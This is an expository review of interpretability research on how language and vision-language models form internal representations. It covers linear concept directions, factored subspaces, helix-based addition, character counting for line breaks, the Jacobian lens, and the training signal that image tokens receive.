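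*Structure Before Collapse* describes what transformers learned from three toy languages of this kind. In the simplest, each input contained an arbitrary ID number, a colour term such as "dark red" and a shape term such as "small circle", and the model had to output the single label "red circle". Nothing in the loss makes "red circle" closer to "red square" than to "blue star". Yet after 30 passes through the data, the final vectors for the 800 inputs clustered by shared colour and shape. For some models, the similarities between vectors correlated almost perfectly with the number of shared attributes. By 10,000 passes this structure had weakened, and the vectors had moved towards a state in which all labels are equally far apart. The largest models showed both phases most strongly, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the early clustering.

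The grouping seems to come from overlap in the inputs, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory leaves out because it assumes that training can place each context vector freely. The researchers reproduced the rise and fall in a much simpler model, which adds up the vectors of the input tokens and scales the sum to a fixed length. There, "dark red" contributes to the vectors for both red circles and red squares, so an update that moves one also moves the other. They proved that, under certain conditions on the starting weights, the first training step pushes the vectors towards the grouping by attributes, while the lowest possible loss requires equal separation. Without the scaling, the grouping remained at the end of training.

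The other two languages were closer to real ones. One had subjects, verbs and objects, with some classes much more common than others. The other had nested brackets, whose structure determined which earlier word restricted what the last word could be. In both, the grouping by meaning strengthened early and then weakened, though in the nested language it peaked later, and narrow models kept more of it.

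Language models usually see each passage only once or a few times, so they may well stop in the early phase. The experiments can't establish this, because they used thousands of passes over the same data and only one prediction per example. The researchers point out that the first few words of a document recur with different continuations. Those short contexts may help the model get started, or they may be too small a share of the training data to matter.

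### Why one direction serves many pairs of words

The patterns in the table of next words may or may not match human concepts. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) start with the concepts instead. They assume that text comes from binary concepts, such as royal or not and male or female, and derive how a model should encode them. Each context determines some of the concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the person is royal but not whether the person is male. The remaining concepts then take random values, which may depend on one another in any way, and each full combination corresponds to exactly one token, such as "king" or "queen".

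Let *f*(*x*) be the model's vector for a context and *g*(*y*) its vector for a token. The softmax implies that

$$\ln \frac{p(\text{king} \mid x)}{p(\text{queen} \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \big( g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen}) \big)$$

If gender is independent of all other concepts, this quantity is the same constant in every context that leaves gender open, and the pair "man" and "woman" gives the same constant. The differences *g*(king) − *g*(queen) and *g*(man) − *g*(woman) therefore have the same dot product with all of these context vectors. The two differences must be equal, except for any component at right angles to all of these vectors.

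This gives a reason for a pattern that researchers first noticed in older word vectors, but it relies on the strong assumption that concepts are independent. In real text, gender correlates with jobs, names and much else. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the differences lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

The second argument applies to contexts that do settle the concept, and it relies on gradient descent. If a context makes clear that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have no probability compared with "queen", so the dot product above should go to minus infinity. Many directions allow this and bring the loss towards zero, but an earlier theorem about losses of this shape shows that gradient descent converges to the one that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. The difference between "king" and "queen" has to separate the same contexts as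 the difference between "man" and "woman", so both grow in the same direction. If the context vectors are trained at the same time, from suitable starting values, their difference lines up with that direction too.

The proof covers one concept at a time with a simplified loss, so it leaves out any competition between concepts. But in simulations with three to seven dependent concepts, difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The directions also stayed fairly consistent when the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were concepts.

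The agreement was clearly weaker in the language model LLaMA-2. Jiang and colleagues took word pairs for 27 concepts and computed the difference between the two words' vectors in each pair. Differences for the same concept lined up to some extent, while those for unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular. They also compared the model's vectors for French and Spanish versions of the same passages. The average difference lined up better with the directions for related word pairs than with those for unrelated ones.

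### When a model's vectors reveal the concepts

Few concepts in real text have a one-to-one relation with tokens. Several combinations of emotions can lead a writer to the same sentence, and a speaker's intention may leave no trace in the words. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, therefore drop that assumption and also allow concepts with more than two values. They conclude that a perfect predictor's final vector is approximately

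$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\ln p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

where $c_i$ runs over every combination of concept values, and *A* and *b* are fixed. The vector is a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would give to the concepts after reading the context. This resembles a belief state, except that it contains logarithms of the probabilities. If two contexts differ in a single binary concept and each leaves little doubt about any of the concepts, their vectors differ along a fixed direction. This would explain why a linear probe can read a concept and why adding a vector to the activations can change it.

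The result depends on several conditions. The model must have enough tokens with sufficiently different vectors, which is almost certain with randomly initialised weights. The context and the next token together must nearly determine all the concepts. If they determine the concepts exactly, the formula is exact. Otherwise, two more conditions are needed to keep the error small: the reference tokens used in the proof must give nearly the same probabilities for the concepts, and replacing one reference token with another after any given context must barely change the log-probabilities.

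Liu and colleagues find this natural because one concept can lead to many different words. It seems more doubtful for tokens such as "goalkeeper" and "parliament", which point to very different topics. The matrix *A* is built from differences in what the reference tokens indicate about the concepts, so reducing those differences can weaken the signal as well as the error.

Even when the formula holds, it is not enough to recover every concept from the final vector, because *A* generally has no inverse. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, while the vector has perhaps a few thousand numbers.

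Liu and colleagues tested one consequence of the theory on the LLaMA-2 and Pythia model families. For each of the same 27 concepts, they computed a direction from the differences between paired words and trained a linear classifier on the same words. Each classifier aligned closely with its own concept's direction and much less with the other 26. The close alignment is weak evidence for the theory, because a classifier trained on those words would probably align with their difference under many other theories too. The weaker alignment with the other directions is more informative, since it suggests that these concepts interfere little with one another. Sparse autoencoders, which were trained without labels, recovered the concepts less well. On average, the best-matching feature had a correlation of less than 0.8 with the classifier's probability.

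### Independent parts in separate subspaces

A model saves space by tracking independent parts separately, and the saving grows quickly with the number of parts. Suppose a reader of a diary thinks there is an 80% chance that it is raining and a 60% chance that the writer is at home. If the two are independent, the four combinations have probabilities of 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. Storing these jointly takes three numbers, since the four must sum to 1, but all four can be calculated from the two original probabilities. With five independent parts that have three states each, storing them jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while storing them separately takes 5 × 2 = 10.

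In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues tested which form a transformer learns. They ran five hidden processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3. At every step, each process emitted a symbol, and the five symbols together determined one of 432 tokens. The model received only the token's number, which did not show that the token combined five symbols.

At the start of training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in the model's activations. By the end, 11 were enough. In theory, the factored form should need 10 and the joint form 135. This model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint form, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results. When the researchers varied one process and held the others fixed, the activations moved mostly within a plane, and the five planes were nearly at right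 angles to one another. The token vectors already reflected the five hidden symbols before the first layer. Models also learned the factored form when each process in a chain depended on the ones before it.

The softmax probably helps produce the separate subspaces. When the parts are independent, the log-probability of a token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its five symbols. A model can compute this sum from separate subspaces because a dot product adds up their contributions. Token frequencies must matter too. A Mess3 process can emit any of its symbols at any time, so a table that records only which tokens are possible would contain no information about these processes.

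Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens, chosen at random, with random ones. If one of a token's five symbols is very unlikely, the whole token is probably noise, so the other four symbols are less reliable too. Beliefs about the five processes therefore become correlated, and the factored form loses information because it tracks each process separately. At every noise level, the models still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise, the activations stayed close to the factored form. With more noise, they later spread into extra dimensions, and the models predicted better.

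The models learned the five parts first, which Shai and colleagues interpret as a built-in preference for factoring. Tracking the parts separately may also give most of the available improvement in prediction, so the gradient produces that first and the correlations later, much as larger singular values come first in the account of Zhao and Thrampoulidis. The finding concerns how the information is arranged. Like the fractal in the earlier Mess3 experiment, it cannot show whether a model keeps more than its next-token probabilities.

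### Which statistics survive at which layer

In the RRXOR experiment, the layers together held more information than the final layer alone. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) traces how this kind of information changes from layer to layer, using a walker that takes 20 random steps left, right, up or down on a square grid and must finish at a fixed point. Small transformers saw only the first few moves and predicted the next one.

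A model needs the walker's position and the number of steps taken to predict the whole future, but it needs less information to predict only the next step. If the walker must return to its starting point and is four squares to the right of it with twelve steps left, it goes left with probability 0.44, up or down with probability 0.22 each, and right with probability 0.11. A walker five squares to the right with fifteen steps left has exactly the same probabilities for its next step, even though its whole future is different, because those probabilities depend only on the ratio of distance to remaining steps.

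After the first attention layer, the transformers represented position as the average displacement per step and time as the logarithm of the number of steps. Together, these quantities accounted for 86 to 99% of the variation in the activations. Most of what the layer represented was therefore position and time, which a successful probe alone would not show.

The attention head gave nearly equal weight to every earlier move, and the value vectors for the four moves were arranged like a compass, with left opposite right and up opposite down. For the moves right, right, up, left, right, the average move is 0.4 squares right and 0.2 squares up. Averaging discards the order of the moves, which has no bearing on the future.

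The researchers also trained models on walkers with two possible endpoints and on walkers that had to avoid obstacles. At three positions in the obstacle version, the walker could move only up or down, with the same probabilities at all three, but the paths that could follow differed. After attention, the models still represented the three positions differently, although predicting the next step didn't require it. On a similarity score that ignores rotation and has a maximum of 1, well-trained models of different walkers scored 0.95 to 0.97 after attention, so their maps were nearly the same. The MLP then reshaped each map to fit that walker's next-step probabilities, and the scores dropped, for one pair from 0.82 to 0.43.

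The extra information about position is probably there because keeping it takes little computation. One round of averaging removes the order of the moves, but the model would need more computation to discard the position as well. Pre-caching is not needed to explain why the information is there.

How cleanly a model separates quantities before its last layer seems to depend on which operations its architecture makes easy. The grid-walker researchers trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted as well as the transformers. Linear probes could read position and time from them, but these quantities were mixed with other variation and didn't form a separate stage. Shai and colleagues similarly found that small recurrent networks closely matched the transformers' factored form, but larger ones spread the variation over more dimensions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure does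 not depend on the architecture, because it comes from how the model learns probabilities. Their conclusion is compatible with these results because their theorems are about the vectors that enter the final softmax, and the map of the grid appears earlier. A softmax output may be enough to favour directions in the last layer.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Some concepts cannot fit on a single line. The days of the week form a cycle, and no line can place every day next to both the day before it and the day after it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models have features that need more than one dimension, including a circle for the days of the week.

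This rules out the strict claim that every concept is one direction, but most of the theories above don't depend on it. Jiang and colleagues accept that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension, and suggest this as one reason for the weaker agreement in LLaMA-2. In Liu and colleagues' formula, only a concept with two values reduces to a single direction. In the experiment with five hidden processes, the belief about each process filled a plane. Shai and colleagues suggest that such planes may explain why some sparse autoencoder features are active on a large share of inputs, even though the method assumes that each feature is rarely active.

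The revised claim, that concepts occupy low-dimensional subspaces, is easier to satisfy and so harder to refute. For example, a plane can hold almost any arrangement of seven points. The claim is most informative when a theory predicts the arrangement in advance, as one did for the five processes.

### Can representations be fractured and entangled?

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They propose that ordinary gradient training can leave a network with a "fractured entangled representation", in which one regularity is handled in several disconnected pieces and things that should be independent are mixed together, even though the network's output is correct. Their main demonstration uses small networks that each reproduce a single image. It shows that a network can produce good output from disorganized internal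 representations, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in language models trained on large, varied collections of text.

Shai and colleagues present their results as a reason for optimism. They knew the true parts in advance, and the transformers separated them without being instructed to, even when this made predictions worse. They expect large models to separate parts too, because representing everything in a large body of text jointly would take impossibly many dimensions.

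That argument counts against the joint form, but a fractured representation can also be small. It can store a rule as many special cases, as Othello-GPT seems to do when it updates its board. The five processes were also designed to be separate, unlike the topics, speakers and grammar of ordinary text, which affect one another. In the grid-walker study, the recurrent networks predicted as well as the transformers without separating the map from everything else, which supports part of Kumar and colleagues' case.

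## Do language models trained on ordinary text build and use such structure?

Some quantities that affect the next token in ordinary text are easy to calculate, such as the sum of two numbers or the length of a line. Several studies have looked for such a quantity inside a large language model and traced its effect on the output. Some examined base models, and others chatbots, whose further training makes them weaker evidence about next-token prediction itself.

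### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places and of things with dates through the Llama-2 base models, which range from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and trained a linear probe, using ridge regression, to predict latitude and longitude, or the date. The place names covered the world, the United States and New York City, according to *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), which applied the idea to 117 parts of the body. The coordinates could be recovered with linear probes, so next-token prediction was enough to make a place's position linearly decodable from the model's activations on its name.

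A successful probe here did not show that the model uses the coordinates. For example, the names of northern towns probably occur more often near words about snow, so a direction that tracks such words would also track latitude.

It also did not settle how the information is arranged. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reexamined the same data in the 7-billion-parameter model, using 29,503 songs, books and films and 17,381 places in the mainland United States, and found that the model's representations of the dates and places lie on curved shapes. A linear regression can succeed on a curve, just as the height of a step on a spiral staircase is a linear function of its position in space even though the steps wind around.

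### Adding two numbers with clock dials

Models represent numbers with a shape of this kind, and here interventions show that they use it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The first two are base models, and the name given for the third is that of Llama's base version. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively.

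When the researchers compared GPT-J's activations for different numbers, they found one part that grew steadily with the number and others that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because we count in tens, and modelled the activation for a number *a* as

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]^\top$$

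where *C* is a fitted matrix. With a single period, this is an ordinary helix. We can think of each period as a clock dial with one hand. On the dial with period 10, the hand points the same way for 7, 17 and 27, so it shows the last digit.

To add two numbers, one adds the angles on each dial. Take 27 + 58:

| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 58 | Sum of angles | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
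| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 208.8° | 306° | Its last two digits are 85 |

The steadily growing part distinguishes 85 from 185. The last dial would make the other three unnecessary if it were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 85 into 84 or 86. On the dial with period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart.

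Adding angles is harder for a network than adding vectors. The cosine of a sum is

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

which contains products, so the model can't get the answer's helix by simply adding the two helices together. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce most of the helix for the answer, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads account for about 84% of what all of them contribute.

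Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for the correct number and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table compares this with inserting the whole true activation, its nine directions of greatest variation, or a polynomial fit of the same size. Each figure comes from the layer where the replacement worked best.

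| Task | Whole activation | Nine main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered most of the effect of the true activation. Deleting the helix from the activation did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. This is strong evidence that a model can learn a regular representation of numbers from ordinary text and use it. On three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than the nine main directions, so the activations probably hold something else that matters for those tasks.

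The evidence for how the models add is less complete. All three models have a helix for the answer at the last token, as expected if they add angles, but Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the components only in GPT-J. Earlier work on small transformers found a different method, called "Pizza", in some networks that learned to add on a circle.

### One method or many narrow rules?

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) give a different account of arithmetic in similar models. As Kantamneni and Tegmark summarise it, the models use heuristics implemented by specific neurons rather than a definite algorithm. Othello-GPT similarly seems to update its internal representation of the board with many rules for particular patterns.

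The two accounts of arithmetic conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a neuron becomes active when the hand on the dial with period 10 is near 180°. One researcher could describe it as part of a circuit that reads a helix, and another as a rule that favours answers ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could model the inputs to individual GPT-J neurons with the same periodic functions. The model may therefore represent numbers in a regular way even if it computes the answer with many neurons that each cover some of the cases.

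But the accounts predict different patterns of errors. A single general method should work about equally well for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules should fail on some pairs more than others. GPT-J gets roughly one sum in five wrong, and its representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, where three-digit numbers begin. Both facts suggest that its method is less uniform than a calculator's, though noise in its representation of numbers could also cause many of the errors.

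### Counting characters to the end of a line

Many documents in the training data have lines of limited width, so to predict a line break a model must compute how much room is left on the line. It receives only token numbers, which do not show the length of a word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem.

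In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine including the space before it, so the right prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs only four, so the line continues.

A linear probe could read the number of characters so far with an *R*² of 0.985, but the model stores the count along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. The researchers found the curve by averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in these averages. Ten sparse features cover overlapping stretches of the curve. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The curve is a compromise between giving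 each count its own dimension, which would take far too many dimensions, and using a single line, which would leave neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

The model then compares the count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset, which makes their dot product large when the remaining space falls within a certain range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of that space. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

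Deleting the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In a more precise test, the researchers changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation for count *c*, they replaced the activation *h* by

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

over three adjacent early layers and the last two tokens, keeping the counts at those two tokens consistent with each other. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they edited only the six dimensions. The researchers also composed strings of characters that disrupted the attention heads' counting, much as an optical illusion disrupts sight.

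Claude 3.5 Haiku had training beyond next-token prediction, but this ability almost certainly comes from pretraining. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny pretrained models can place line breaks. An earlier study of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model found that line breaks in fixed-width text formed one of the model's 400 main clusters of predictions. Near the end of a line, the count also helps predict the next token, so direct learning is enough to produce it. Gurnee and colleagues' study cannot show that a base model uses the same curve.

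Later evidence on the curve is mixed. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that deleting a helix-shaped part of the count representation at layer 5 had little effect within the main range of line widths, though errors grew as the lines became wider. Over counts from 20 to 300, the helix accounted for only 18% of the variation in the model before fine-tuning. A model may therefore have other ways to keep count, or the helix may be too simple a description of the curve.

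### Recalling facts in steps and choosing rhymes in advance

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaks with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They found the right ones with the help of an attribution graph, which shows, for a single prompt, which features raise or lower the activity of others on the way to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on an 18-layer model, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

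In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph linked Dallas to features for Texas, and those features to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently worked out the state as a separate step, because the replacement would not have changed its answer this way if it had used only a stored link from Dallas to Austin.

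Another prompt asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the second line ended in "habit" instead. This is clearer evidence of preparation than a probe's ability to predict future words, but it doesn't settle the dispute over look-ahead in base models, since later training may have taught Claude to plan its rhymes.

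The researchers estimate that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the ones that worked, so they show that such mechanisms exist in the model but are a poor guide to how often the model uses them.

### Directions for words the model might produce

Anthropic researchers have since proposed a more general way to find such intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model more likely to produce a given word, either now or later. They start from a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer ℓ and position *t*, and calculate its effect on the final layer at that position and every later one. They then average over positions and a thousand prompts:

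$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The researchers multiply an activation by this matrix and apply the model's usual output step to get a ranked list of words. They call this method the Jacobian lens, because a matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian. The lens also gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. To intervene, they measure how strongly an activation points along two of these directions, swap the two values and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

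For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a couplet whose second line would have ended in "coming fight", replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, replacing that step produced the answer matching the new one 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

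The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6", so the researchers compared how early in the model each kind of exchange worked. Exchanging the intermediate steps worked earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the intermediate step before it had calculated the answer.

The lens directions were also chosen for their effect on words, so finding that they affect words would be unsurprising. The researchers therefore found the intermediate steps without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing. They split each average into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce, which held only 10 to 15% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder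 but held the relevant lens directions at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. Most of what a probe would detect about the intermediate step therefore had little influence on the answer.

How much these directions matter depends heavily on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every case, so the information was always present but influenced only some of the outputs.

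The researchers found a similar split when they returned to line breaks. While the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked the model for the length of a line, the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model apparently counts in one form to place line breaks and converts it to another when it has to state the count.

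The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that many processes in the brain can read from a small shared store of information. The comparison has some support, because when the researchers exchanged "France" for "China", the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. But only 76 of 192 such exchanges succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Exchanges of number words succeeded least often, which would make sense if the model mostly calculates with something like the helix.

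The lens has other limits. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, its output is sometimes impossible to interpret, and the researchers cannot predict which tasks will depend on it. Removing the ten most active lens directions at each position left most next-token predictions on ordinary text intact, so much of the computation behind those predictions must happen elsewhere. However, the heaviest version of this removal brought accuracy on multi-step questions close to zero.

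The paper concludes that next-token prediction alone is enough to produce the workspace, because a base model already has it. However, its comparisons of a base model with the further-trained version rely on what the lens shows, while the exchanges described above were done in finished Claude models. The comparisons also show that later training changes the workspace's contents. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the further-trained model while it was still processing the user's message, and "pain", "now" and "feels" in the base model. Pretraining probably creates these directions, but the evidence that models reason with them comes mainly from models with further training.

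### A map that models draw but rarely use

A regular arrangement can also have almost no influence on a task that seems to require it. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated common words on a grid and gave language models a list of the words visited on a random walk across it. The prompt never mentioned the grid, but after enough steps the models' activations for the words formed the same grid, with neighbouring words close together.

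Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use this layout. They used OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3, all instruction-tuned, and measured how closely distances between activations matched distances on the grid. When the walk formed the start of the model's own answer, the models reliably continued it with a neighbouring word. When the same walk appeared in the user's message and the models had to continue it in their reply, they often failed, even with longer walks, although their activations reflected the layout at least as well as in the first case.

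In a second test, the prompt gave the walk followed by pairs of words that obeyed a rule, such as "move two squares down", and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. Even on the easiest grid, which was four-by-four, they were right only about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The words' activations also reflected the grid less well in the example pairs than in the walk, which suggests the models did not carry the layout over to the new task. Commercial reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did only somewhat better.

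The models may not rely on the map to continue the walk correctly either. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can find a valid next word by copying one that appeared beside the current word earlier in the walk. The map could then be a by-product of attention, which tends to make neighbours' vectors alike when it mixes in the vectors of nearby words. This would explain why the map appears so readily but has so little effect.

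The same paper reports that a different prompt can get models to use the layout. This prompt gives several demonstrations before the real question, each with a complete walk and its own word pairs. The failure that Lepori and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed limit of these models. It is also weak evidence about the effects of pretraining alone, because their models had further training, and models learn the format that caused the most trouble, a user's message followed by a reply, mainly at that later stage.

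## What training signal do images receive in a vision-language model?

During a language model's training, almost every token is both a prediction target and context for later predictions. The same is true of the text that a vision-language model learns to write, but its images are usually only context. The reasons for expecting a predictor to represent the process behind its data therefore apply only partly to images.

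### From pixels to visual tokens

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. This mechanism is often an adapter, a small trained network that maps the encoder's output to the language model's input space. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) describes connecting a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model with an adapter as the dominant approach.

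The encoder usually cuts the image into square patches, turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a transformer in which every patch can attend to every other. For example, one encoder that Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, used takes images of 336 × 336 pixels in patches of 14 × 14, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The adapter converts each patch's vector into a visual token $p_i$, which has the same length as the vectors $e_i$ that the language model uses for text tokens. The language model then receives one sequence:

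$$[\,p_1, \dots, p_{576},\ e_1, \dots, e_m\,]$$

The language model then processes visual and text tokens with the same layers and weights. The text comes after the image, so text positions can attend to the visual tokens.

Developers differ in which parts they train, and when. Krojer and colleagues trained only the adapter, a three-layer MLP, and froze the encoder and the language model. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) describes how two widely used models are trained. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder stays frozen while the adapter learns from image-text pairs, and instruction tuning follows. In Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder and adapter train together with the language model.

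In *VIVAS*, Kan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a full training process on a larger scale. They trained a language model on about 10 trillion tokens of text, then trained the encoder, adapter and language model together on another 2.4 trillion tokens that included images. They finished with both fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning, which together used only about 4 billion tokens.

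### A loss with no terms for the image

Suppose the text consists of an instruction, $y_1$ to $y_n$, and a caption, $y_{n+1}$ to $y_T$. Krojer and colleagues write the training loss as

$$L = -\sum_{t=n+1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, \text{image})$$

The image serves only as context that the model can use to predict the text. With 576 visual tokens, a 10-token instruction and a 200-token caption, the model processes 786 positions, but the loss has only 200 terms, one for each caption token. A visual token can't be an ordinary prediction target because it is a list of continuous numbers and the softmax covers only the text vocabulary. If the caption directly follows the image, the model predicts the caption's first word at the last image position.

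Rofin and colleagues split the gradient that shapes a feature at one position into direct learning, pre-caching (later positions read the feature through attention) and circuit sharing (the same weights learned it for other positions). Extending the split to images is a deduction from the loss formula and not a published result. If position *i* holds a visual token, no loss term belongs to it, so $g_i$ and $\tilde{g}_i$ are both zero, which leaves

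$$\text{direct} = 0, \qquad \text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j \in \text{caption}} (g_j - \tilde{g}_j), \qquad \text{shared} = \sum_{j \in \text{caption}} \tilde{g}_j$$

The adapter therefore learns only from gradients that flow back from the caption through attention. Myopic training, which blocks such gradients, reduced GPT-2's accuracy only slightly, but in a vision-language model it would leave the adapter at its random starting weights.

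The shared part is what the language model's weights learned at other positions. They learned most of it from text, much of it before the model received any image, and some from other image patches that helped predict captions. If the language model stays frozen, everything its layers do to a visual token is a by-product of learning to process text.

A perfect predictor of captions must keep every difference between images that would change the probability of some text. Take two photographs of a kitchen that differ only in the grain of the table. If the grain never affects what people write, the model can treat the photographs as identical and still predict perfectly. A perfect predictor of images would have to keep track of the grain, because the grain helps predict the next patch of table. How much image detail a captioning model must keep therefore depends on how detailed and varied the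 text is. Kan and colleagues go further and argue that text-only training encourages models to discard fine detail. The loss gives the model no reason to use capacity on detail that doesn't help predict the text, though it doesn't directly reward discarding that detail.

### How much signal gets through?

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki derived part of this result for the standard loss. At the last layer, the gradient for a visual token is exactly zero, because no text position reads that layer's output at image positions. At the layer before, the signal has to pass through one round of attention. If $h_{K-1}(s)$ is the activation of visual token *s* in the second-to-last layer, *j* runs over the text positions that count towards the loss, and $a_{js}$ is the weight that position *j* gives to *s* in the last layer's attention, then

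$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{K-1}(s)} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{j} a_{js} \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_K(j)} \right\rVert$$

where *C* is a constant. A patch that gets almost no attention therefore gets almost no training signal at this layer. This is less damaging than it sounds. Lower layers have many more routes to the text, including routes through other patches, and small contributions from hundreds of patches add up in the weights that they share. The bound shows that the signal for a single patch can be very weak near the top of the model, but not that training on captions is weak overall.

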